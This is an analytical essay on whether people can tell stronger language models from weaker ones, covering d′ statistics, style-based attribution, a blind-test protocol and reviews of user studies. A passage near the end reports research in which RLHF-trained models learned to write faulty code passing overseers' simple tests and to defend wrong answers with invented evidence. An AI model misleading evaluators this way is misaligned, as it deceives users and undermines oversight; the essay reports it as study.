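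Answers from two different models sometimes differ only slightly more often than two answers from the same model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on eight models that were repeatedly asked about their views. On average, two answers from the same model disagreed 13% of the time, and answers from different models disagreed 22% of the time. If each answer is yes or no, and a triangle test uses two answers from model A and one from model B, these averages imply that all three answers agree 71.5% of the time, so the reader has to guess. B's answer is the odd one out 15.5% of the time, and one of A's answers is the odd one out 13% of the time. A reader who notices every disagreement would therefore pick B only 39% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing alone.

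This variation can be added to Thurstone's model. Let *D* be the average difference in perceived quality between the two models, σ the reader's own noise, and τ the spread in quality between one model's answers to the same question. Then

d′ = D / √(σ² + τ²).

If τ is as large as σ, a d′ that would have been 1 falls to 0.71, and a 2-AFC test needs about twice as many answers. Reading more attentively can reduce σ but not τ.

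A model's correctness also varies from one attempt to the next. One part of *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on satellite images, gave each model three attempts at 226 questions. Each of the six leading models got between 11 and 28 questions right on some attempts and wrong on others, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna did so on 100. Testers should therefore show different answers to different readers. If 200 people all see the same pair of answers, they could easily all be judging a bad attempt by the better model.

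Variation between a model's answers also changes what a control pair measures. When both answers come from Claude, one may still be better, so someone who prefers it may be right, whereas someone who prefers one of two identical potato chips is mistaken. Same-model pairs show how often people report a difference or a preference when the choice of model can't be the reason.

### Recognising a model by its style

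Suppose a participant notices that one answer has spaces around its dashes, recognises this as a habit of Claude's, and remembers reading that Claude leads the rankings. She picks that answer as the stronger one and is right, without having checked any of its facts.

Some language models can tell which lab's model wrote a text, but they can almost never identify the exact version, which a reader would need to know to judge its strength. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then gave other models one text at a time, with no list of candidates, and asked which model had written it. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Fable 5.2, the best of them, named the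 exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

Many of the clues have nothing to do with quality. According to the models' explanations, GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before the last item in a list, while Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Some of a lab's style also carries over to new releases. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) presents a trained program that identified the source of a text with 74% accuracy even when both the subject area and the model version had changed. No people took part in this experiment or in the attribution tests by Desai and colleagues, and ordinary readers are probably much worse at identifying sources. But someone who uses one chatbot every day may well learn to recognise its style.

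A tester can remove much of this by asking both models for answers of the same length, stripping out the formatting, and standardising the quotation marks and dashes. Having a third model rewrite both answers would be a mistake, because the rewriting could correct errors or add new ones. Some clues are also part of an answer's quality. According to the models' comments on the news articles, Gemini invented named sources and quotations, while GPT pointed out gaps in the evidence without filling them. Editing out that difference would remove something a careful reader ought to notice.

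The best design shows half of the participants the models' answers in their original style and the other half answers with standardised formatting. The first version is closer to real use. If people do well in the first version but score near chance in the second, they were relying mostly on style and formatting.

Choosing models with similar styles can also help. Two models from the same lab usually share a style, so recognising the lab doesn't help readers tell them apart. Some models from different labs may also share a style. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by GLM-5.3 and by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that some Chinese labs have trained their models on Claude's output. A test of Claude against GLM-5.3 would give readers fewer stylistic clues than a test of Claude against GPT.

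### Prompts that leave nothing to detect

The best current models answer most simple questions correctly, even questions that researchers have selected because models fail them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and grouped each one they kept with close variants, for a total of 544 questions. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

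This leaves very little for a user to notice. Suppose a perfect fact-checker sees one answer from each of two models, picks the correct one if only one is correct, and guesses otherwise. If the stronger model is right with probability *pₛ* and the weaker with probability *p_w*, the fact-checker identifies the stronger model with probability

½ + (pₛ − p_w)/2.

This holds whether or not the models tend to fail on the same questions. With success rates of 98% and 96%, the fact-checker would pick the stronger model 51% of the time. Even though the fact-checker never misses an error, a 2-AFC test would need about 15,500 answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing.

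Kelly and colleagues also measured how often models were consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. By that measure, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. A fact-checker who compared batches of answers from the best and worst models, judging only whether each batch was error-free, would pick the more reliable model 56% of the time. About 430 judgments would then be enough, though each would take longer.

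Everyday requests probably contain a mixture of prompts that separate two models and prompts that don't. Suppose 10% of prompts separate them, users pick the stronger model on 80% of those, and they guess on the rest. Their overall success rate is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 50% = 53%.

A tester would need about 1,700 answers to detect this with randomly drawn prompts, but only 18 with the separating prompts alone. The d′ would be 1.19 on the separating prompts and about 0.11 overall, so the same users could seem quite good at telling the models apart or almost unable to, depending on how the tester chose the prompts.

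The 53% applies to a single request, and users can do better by comparing the models on many. Suppose a user sends the same 20 requests to both models. If they count every comparison equally, including those where they are guessing, the majority favours the stronger model only about 60% of the time. If they can tell which requests were informative and ignore the rest, they identify the stronger model about 80% of the time.

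Sorting prompts by the two models' average success rate is fairer than testing only the prompts on which the stronger model did better. Weaker models sometimes do better, and leaving out those prompts would make strength look easier to perceive than it is.

### A protocol

The tester first chooses two models, at the settings ordinary users normally get, and collects about 300 real requests from such users. Each model answers each request ten times. Specialists or automatic checks grade all 6,000 answers, and the tester uses the grades to sort the requests into easy, medium and hard groups of about 100 each. The tester also uses them to calculate the fact-checker's success rate at each level of difficulty. Grades will be less reliable for tasks with no clear right answer, such as writing a condolence note, so the tester should report those requests separately.

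Participants then work in three groups.

| Group | People | What each person gets | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 200 | 12 pairs from two models, 12 pairs from one model | Did one model write both answers, or did two? |
| Strength | 200 | 18 pairs from two models, 6 pairs from one model | Which answer came from the stronger model? |
| Long sessions | 110 | Two hours of work, one with each model (for 28 people, the same model twice) | In which hour did you have the stronger model? |

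Separate groups are safer than asking everyone all the questions, because answering one question can bias the answer to the next. ISO warns of this for odd-one-out and preference questions. In the first two groups, both answers in a pair respond to the same request, and the tester draws them at random from the ten that each model wrote. The tester spreads each type of pair, two-model and same-model, evenly across the difficulty levels. Half of the people in each of these groups see the original style and half see standardised formatting. Both answers appear at the same time, because a difference in speed could identify a model. The tester also removes any sentence in which a model names itself.

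The difference group judges whether the same model wrote both answers. Asking whether the answers are different would be pointless, because they nearly always are. People who have never seen one model answer the same question twice don't know how much variation to expect, so participants first see a few labelled examples from a third model that isn't in the test. Using the tested models as examples would teach participants to recognise them.

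The main result is how much more often people say "two models" for two-model pairs than for same-model pairs. If people say it for 20% of same-model pairs, detecting a d′ of 1 takes about 200 pairs of each kind, and detecting a d′ of 0.5 takes about 2,700. With 100 people in each style condition, the tester has 1,200 pairs of each kind per condition, which is more than enough to detect a d′ of 1 but not enough to detect a d′ of 0.5.

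Participants in the strength group read that the stronger model is the one that succeeds more often at tasks with checkable results. They have to choose, even if they are guessing. At each difficulty level, each style condition yields 600 answers about two-model pairs, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 55%, or a d′ of about 0.18. This assumes that the answers are roughly independent. The test will be somewhat less sensitive if people differ a lot in skill or if a few odd requests strongly affect the results.

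The same-model pairs in this group have no right answer, but they show what people treat as a sign of strength. Suppose participants choose the longer answer in 70% of same-model pairs, and the stronger model wrote the longer answer in 60% of two-model pairs. If length alone drove their choices, participants would pick the stronger model in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of two-model pairs. A score of 54% in this group would be no evidence that people had noticed anything about quality. Length is a realistic worry, since it was the main clue people used to identify GPT-4's answers in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

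Repeated trials show whether a few people are much better than the rest. Over 18 trials, someone with an 80% chance of being right on each one would average about 14 correct answers, and someone guessing would average 9. But about three in 200 guessers would reach 14 by luck, so the tester should retest the high scorers before concluding that they have a talent for this.

**Long sessions.** These participants use the models for real work, such as planning a trip or building a small website, and test the results by using them. The two tasks need to be similar but not identical, because people would do the same task better the second time. Eighty-two people use both models, which is enough to detect a d′ of 0.5, and half of them start with the stronger one. Another 28 use the same model twice, to show whether people tend to favour the first hour or the second. Each person gives only one answer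 for two hours of work, so this is the most expensive part of the test. It is also the part most like real use, so a tester with little money might reasonably do it first and skip the difference group.

The tester should publish each success rate next to the fact-checker's rate for the same prompts. If people in the strength group score 51% on hard prompts where a fact-checker would score 65%, they mostly missed a difference that fact-checking could detect. If they score 51% on easy prompts where a fact-checker would do the same, they did as well as anyone could by checking facts.

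To estimate how people would do in everyday use, the tester weights each difficulty level by how common it is. Suppose people score 50% on easy prompts, 55% on middling ones and 70% on hard ones. If 85% of everyday requests are easy, 10% are middling and 5% are hard, the overall success rate is 51.5%. The unweighted average is higher, at 58%, because the tester chose to use equal numbers of each.

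## Experiments in which users did not know which model they had

Nobody appears to have run that full protocol. Researchers have run other blind experiments on language models, mostly to answer other questions, such as whether advertising changes people's opinion of a chatbot or whether some models write more moving stories. A few of the results can be converted to d′. Others show that people did better work with a better model, but that their opinion of the model depended on something else.

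### A chatbot under a false description

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave 162 people one model each and misled two-thirds of them about which one it was. They used a bottom, middle and top-tier model from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, participants read a page about the model they would supposedly use, which gave its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a better model than the one they would use ("oversold"), and the rest read about a worse one ("undersold").

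Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot: reproducing a target picture, writing a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and turning sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10. Participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale, and its apparent intelligence on a seven-point scale, before and after the session. GPT-5 graded the finished work.

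The quality of participants' work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true tier (p = 0.0006), while the model's description had no detectable effect on quality (0.14, p = 0.28). The description did affect participants' opinions of the model. Before using it, participants whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence 5.46 on average, and those whose model had been undersold rated it 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed.

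The description also changed how people worked. On the letters task, oversold participants sent more messages, but shorter ones, and the phrases they submitted were closer to the chatbot's wording (a similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.17 for undersold participants).

Morabito and colleagues interpret the narrowing gap as people updating towards reality. The undersold group had better models on average, since a top-tier model can't be oversold and a bottom-tier one can't be undersold, so its ratings may have risen because people perceived good work. But they may also have risen because the effect of reading one web page wore off.

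To separate these explanations, we would have to compare people who read the same page but used different models. For example, we could check whether, among those who read that they had GPT-5, the people who really had it gave higher ratings than the people who had GPT-3.5. Morabito and colleagues publish no such comparison. One of their regressions includes the true tier, but they give its result only for the gap between the true tier and the described one. So we don't know whether the ratings tracked the model's real strength at all. Reanalyzing the data would be worthwhile, because 54 people used a top-tier model and 54 used a bottom-tier one, which is enough to detect a difference in ratings of about half a standard deviation.

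The researchers tested whether people who produced better work came to think more highly of the model, and found no detectable link. Impressions depended more on whether the model met people's expectations. They also improved when people grew more confident about working with it (coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.36 for intelligence). The result for expectations isn't very surprising, since saying that a chatbot exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it went up.

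The quality of the work and the change in ratings of intelligence could still be weakly linked. With 162 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.05 and 0.26. Quality might also affect the ratings indirectly, because people whose work scored higher gained slightly more confidence (r = 0.21).

Participants did give lower ratings when a task went badly. On a scale from 1 (the model fell short of expectations) to 3 (it exceeded them), they gave the picture task an average of about 1.6, the lowest of any task, and the job message about 2.3. But the picture task was also the one where the chatbot's tier made no significant difference to the result, because the image generator DALL-E 3 drew every picture and the chatbot only refined the request.

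The study had only nine people for each combination of true and described model. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the letters last, so the description may have mattered most for the letters either because that task was open-ended or because it came at the end.

The grading is a bigger concern. Morabito and colleagues consider GPT-5 about as good a grader as a person because its grades correlated at 0.30 with the average of three human raters, and the human raters also correlated at 0.30 with one another. But an average of three raters' grades is less noisy than a single rater's, so a fourth human rater of the same quality should correlate with that average at about 0.41. GPT-5's correlation with the human average was only 0.17 on the job message and 0.16 on the letters, the two tasks where stronger models did significantly better. GPT-5 also graded some work that participants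 had produced with GPT-5. With grades this noisy, we would expect only a weak correlation between grades and users' impressions, even if users were good judges of their own work.

Since each participant used only one model, nobody could compare two models or say which was stronger. The experiment measured ratings, so it is closest to a preference test. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), another study of this kind, also found little. Its 150 participants each used a model from one of three companies, and it detected no difference in how favourably they rated them (p = 0.275), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

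### What a label can do

The landing page contained several pieces of false information, but a two-word label can be enough to change people's preferences. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. In the blind version, the workers guessed which text was by the person and then said which they preferred. They guessed right 50% of the time for rewritten encyclopedia paragraphs and persuasive essays (d′ = 0 for both), and 57% of the time for news summaries (d′ = 0.25). Zhu and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the texts apart, which is a little too strong for the summaries, because random guessing would hardly ever produce 57% in 1,800 judgments.

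Without labels, 55% of workers preferred the AI's summary. Among other workers who saw the same texts with labels, 39% preferred it when the label correctly said that an AI had written it, and 77% when the label falsely said "Human Generated". Swapping the labels shifted preference by about 1.4 in units of d′, while the d′ for telling the unlabelled summaries apart was only 0.25.

These labels only distinguished people from machines. But if a famous model's name has even part of the same effect, users who can see the name could seem to recognise the stronger model when they are only responding to its reputation.

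### Two answers side by side

In blind comparisons of single answers, each person sees answers from at least two models. The best-known example is a 2025 website that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. VentureBeat quotes its developer as saying that he had both models write short answers without formatting because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". He evidently believed that people could tell the models apart by layout alone, though the site didn't test this.

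A slight majority of the visitors who posted their results favoured GPT-5. VentureBeat gives no totals, so the result can't be converted to d′, and people who post their results may not be typical even of the site's visitors. Visitors could choose to judge 5, 10 or 20 pairs. With five pairs, one in sixteen people picking at random would favour the same model every time. With 20 pairs, only about 4% of people picking at random would split 15 to 5 or wider, so a visitor who wanted to know whether their preference was real needed the longest version.

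The site also used GPT-5 without extended reasoning, so it left out much of the model's claimed improvement. For example, OpenAI's figure of 80% fewer factual errors applied only to the reasoning mode.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared GPT-5 and GPT-4o again, this time with reasoning on. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Both stories in a pair came from the same premise, such as a dragon that kidnaps a maid by mistake. The students had to choose the story they preferred, with no ties allowed. GPT-5 and GPT-4o wrote the stories in 40 of the pairs, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote those in the other 20. The two DeepSeek models share a base, but R1 has extra training in reasoning, so comparing them comes closer to isolating what reasoning adds.

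In a larger experiment, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries chat with four unnamed models at once. All four were versions of Meta's Llama. The researchers had trained one on ratings that a broad group of people, including these participants, had given two years earlier. They had trained another on the same ratings and also adapted it to each individual. The other two were original Llama models, one of which had a written description of the user in its instructions. Participants picked a favourite after the first reply and ranked all four after the conversation.

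The table gives the main results of both studies as d′. For the Llama models, it uses the first replies and the head-to-head percentages calculated from Kirk and colleagues' odds ratios.

| Comparison | Preferred the first model | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o, stories | 60.0% | 0.36 | −0.24 to 1.07 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o, stories | 62.9% | 0.47 | −0.15 to 1.23 |
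| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, stories | 42.9% | −0.25 | −0.85 to 0.27 |
| Llama trained on individual and pooled ratings, and original Llama | 59% | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| Llama trained on pooled ratings only, and original Llama | 57% | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.35 |

All of these differences are small by the food industry's standards, but the intervals for the stories are wide enough to include both zero and differences that would be fairly easy to notice. Unlike a d′ from a discrimination test, a d′ from a preference test measures the average difference in people's liking, so opposite tastes can cancel out.

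One of the seven students preferred the reasoning model's story in 48 of the 60 pairs, a d′ of 1.19. Fewer than one in 100,000 people guessing would choose it that often, so this student must have noticed something. Another student chose the reasoning model's story only 22 times, which suggests the opposite taste but could just about be chance. Any two students agreed on which story was better only 52% of the time. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven people guessing would be unanimous on about one pair in 60.

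The differences the students noticed may have had little to do with reasoning. GPT-5, the reasoning model, wrote sentences that were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the students tended to favour it more in pairs where its sentences were shorter by a larger margin (r = −0.59).

The researchers had AI judges score the same stories, using Llama and Qwen models that they had tuned to agree with human ratings of an earlier collection. The judges scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs. They rated DeepSeek-R1 above V3 in 19 of 20, while the students leaned slightly towards V3. Stories have no answer key, so this doesn't show that the judges were right, but it does suggest that the stories differed consistently in ways a reader could in principle have noticed. A company relying on these judges would have concluded that R1 was far better at fiction, even though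 the students didn't prefer it.

In the Llama experiment, length mattered about as much as training. Every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, equivalent to a 61% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Kirk and colleagues also found that, at a given length, people rated conversations higher when the model was more specific and when it flattered them more. The judgments were also noisy. When participants both rated and ranked the four models after the same conversations, they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

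None of this shows that people recognised a stronger model, because the three main versions of Llama were the same size. The fourth came in two sizes, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and each participant got one size and one of two kinds of description. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between these setups minimal. But the average ratings for the two kinds of description were 52 and 59 out of 100, a larger gap than the one between the original and the best model, so ratings for the two sizes may also have differed by more than "minimal" suggests.

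In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated four models' answers to questions about such abuse. The ratings differed between models, but did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed.

The website and both larger studies answer the question about preference. The stories also show that at least one reader noticed a difference. No one in any of them had to say which model was stronger. The newest model in the table is GPT-5, from August 2025, and a test with the much stronger models of late 2026 might give different results.

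### How a better model can help without the user noticing

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found before Morabito and colleagues did that people's opinions of AI help did not match how well they worked with it. The study gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve Python exercises. Each had one of seven models or no AI help, and the instructions called the model only an "AI assistant".

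Programmers who chatted with the larger of two CodeLlama models from Meta finished an exercise about 23% faster than those who chatted with the smaller one, though the 95% interval runs from 3% to 39%. Yet programmers rated the larger model less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for the smaller one. When the models suggested code as people typed, programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's.

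The comments help explain this. In chat, the larger model took about ten seconds to respond and the smaller one about five. As people typed, the larger model often suggested code that was unrelated to what they had already written, or even in the wrong programming language. Programmers could see these faults but not the time they saved, because a person who solves an exercise in five and a half minutes doesn't know that it would have taken six and a half with a different assistant.

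Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not correlate with performance, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. The mismatch comes mostly from the larger CodeLlama, and the difference between its acceptance rate and the smaller version's higher one could be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 both sped people up and got good ratings. GPT-4o got slightly better ratings (6.9, against 6.3 for GPT-3.5 in chat) without making people significantly faster than GPT-3.5 did. However, the researchers added the GPT-4o group later instead of assigning people to it at random. How often programmers kept suggestions was more informative than how often they accepted them. Suggestions from the larger CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 stayed in people's code more often than suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama. This experiment, too, measured preference, and because each person had only one assistant,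 it can't show whether anyone would have noticed a switch.

Even someone who could judge finished work perfectly would often be unable to tell from it which model had helped. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the top and bottom tiers were two steps apart, or about 0.9 standard deviations of work quality. If we compared the grades GPT-5 gave one person with a top-tier model and one with a bottom-tier model, the person with the better grade would have the stronger model about 73% of the time. For neighbouring tiers, this would be true 62% of the time. The rest of the variation in grades comes from things like the person's own skill, luck and noise in the grading. Users normally see only their own work, so they can't make even this comparison.

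Users can also produce part of the improvement from a better model themselves, by adapting to it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly gave each person either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. A program measured how closely each image matched the target.

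People with DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target, but only by 0.19 standard deviations. A random image from their group would score higher than a random image from the other group about 55% of the time. Two images of the same target would be somewhat easier to tell apart, because some targets were harder than others. People with DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this difference in length grew over successive prompts. They were more likely to build on their previous prompt instead of starting again.

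To find out how much these prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran people's prompts through both models. Prompts from DALL-E 2's users produced better results on DALL-E 3, and this gain accounted for 51% of the total improvement. The rest came from the prompts that DALL-E 3's users had written. Running those prompts on DALL-E 2 brought no significant benefit, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could follow it.

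These people could have changed their behaviour without noticing that they had the better model. They only had to notice that adding detail made their next picture closer to the target, which someone could learn without ever having heard of DALL-E 2. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of the model, so the experiment doesn't directly answer any of the three questions. It does show that people can respond to a model's strength without having another model to compare it with.

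Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical account of how users respond. Let θ be the model's capability, *s* the user's skill at writing prompts, *x* the effort the user puts in, and *k* the cost of each unit of effort. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. A user who wants the most quality for the least effort maximises Q − kx. The best level of effort is then

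x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs),

and the quality that results is 1 − k/(θs). A stronger model always improves the result in this account. Jahani and colleagues write that it also makes the user put in more effort, but their formula implies this only while θs is less than about 2.7 times *k*. Above that point, a stronger model leads the user to try less hard. If *k* is 0.1 and θs doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, effort falls by nearly a fifth while quality rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

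A user of a stronger model may work harder and credit the better result to their own persistence, as some people with DALL-E 3 may have done. Or they may get a better result with less work and conclude that the task was easy. To find out that the model was responsible, they would have to repeat the task with a weaker one, as the researchers did when they reran the prompts.

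## Which errors lay readers catch and which need a specialist

A stronger model differs from a weaker one mostly in making fewer mistakes. Suppose a woman asks two models which of her father's medicines are dangerous together, and the weaker one leaves out a pair. Its answer may be just as fluent and as long as the other. A pharmacist would see the omission at once, but the woman would miss it because she doesn't know that the pair is dangerous.

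A small change to an earlier formula shows how much this matters. If two models are right with probabilities *pₛ* and *p_w*, a perfect fact-checker picks the stronger one with probability ½ + (pₛ − p_w)/2. A real reader misses some errors and objects to some answers that are right. Suppose the reader objects to a share *h* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones, chooses the answer they don't object to, and guesses if they object to both or neither. The probability is then

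½ + (h − f)(pₛ − p_w)/2.

If the models are right 90% and 70% of the time, the fact-checker picks the stronger one 60% of the time, and a tester would need about 150 comparisons to distinguish that from guessing. A reader who catches a quarter of the errors and never objects to a right answer would pick the stronger model 52.5% of the time, and the tester would need about 2,500 comparisons.

### Errors that come to light by themselves

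Some errors take no expertise to catch. Anyone who runs a program that crashes or clicks a dead link will notice, so *h* is close to 1. Other errors are discovered too late to help anyone compare models, or are never discovered. An audit may turn up a wrong tax deduction two years later, when the user no longer remembers which chatbot suggested it. A reader may never notice an invented detail in a history essay.

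Code that runs can still be wrong, and training can make its errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that adjusts a model towards answers people approve of. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The researchers therefore used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for such judges, and trained a model to pass them.

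After training, the model's programs were barely more likely to be correct, but the students approved them 14.3 percentage points more often. The students' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. The model had been rewarded for passing simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests the students were likely to try. The students had no way of knowing that their usual checks had stopped working.

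The second half of the study used a reward closer to ordinary practice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before the researchers trained it to please a program that imitated human judges of such arguments, and 65.1% afterwards. When the reward came from arena votes instead, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models defended wrong answers by picking out or inventing favourable evidence.

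The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, so they mostly had to rely on the argument. That makes the task somewhat artificial, although many chatbot users spend less than three minutes on an answer. The models were also very small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters.

These results undermine the formula's assumption that a reader catches the same share of both models' errors. Judges caught 59% of wrong answers before the first kind of training and 35% afterwards. If one model were wrong 40% of the time and readers caught 59% of its errors, they would spot an error in 24% of its answers. If a second model were wrong 60% of the time but its errors were more convincing, so that readers caught only 35% of them, they would spot an error in 21% of its answers. Readers would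 then tend to take the worse model for the stronger one.

### Judging an answer by reading it

Most people who ask about physics or history decide whether to believe the answer by reading it, without testing it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

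In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people had more confidence in the right one 59% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, which users don't normally see, and this probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. We can convert these figures to d′, a measure of how well right answers are told apart from wrong ones, by treating them as results from a two-alternative forced-choice test. This gives a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the people and about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models.

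That d′ measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling two models apart is harder, because both usually give a mixture of right and wrong answers. If one model were right 90% of the time and the other 70%, readers with this ability would favour the better one in only 52% of comparisons.

The participants also had little knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

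In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People did take phrases such as "I am not sure" into account, and their judgments were noticeably more accurate when the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People therefore misjudged answers partly because the explanations left out useful information about the models' reliability that was available in their internal confidence.

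A model's confidence is also a limited guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews newer measurements and finds that models are more confident in a right answer than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its right answers.

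Errors in medical advice matter more and are harder for lay readers to catch, because few people can check them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into high and low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing whether GPT-3 or a doctor had written them. They called 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87% of its low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

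By the formula above, these readers would pick the better model about 54% of the time even if one model gave only high-accuracy answers and the other only low-accuracy ones. They also said they would follow the low-accuracy advice about as readily as the rest (3.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.00 for high-accuracy advice and 3.68 for the doctors').

The result is less damning than it looks, because answers labeled "low accuracy" were not necessarily wrong. An answer could get that label if three of the four physicians said "maybe". The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone with the actual symptom might read more carefully.

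### Confident wording

Readers judge text partly by its tone instead of its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed closely on refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on factual errors (0.64), which take more work to check.

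The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own counts from a careful reading of a sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

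Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing when they rated the answers, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. In another check, which didn't depend on their own judgment, they sometimes swapped in a model's answer to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have shaped how they judged its individual faults. A pleasant answer could likewise get credit for accuracy that nobody has checked.

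### What specialists see in current models

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with the leading models of late 2026, and the results could shift either way. Current models make far fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3% of 91 tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, which any client would notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would catch only by combining several sources.

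Experienced users report something similar. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks the model isn't appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most household uses, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. These are two well-informed writers' opinions, but they fit the mechanism, because a weaker model makes few errors on easy requests that a better one could avoid.

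Some of the best evidence of what specialists see comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these standards. The two were also close on Epoch AI's capability index, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

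A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

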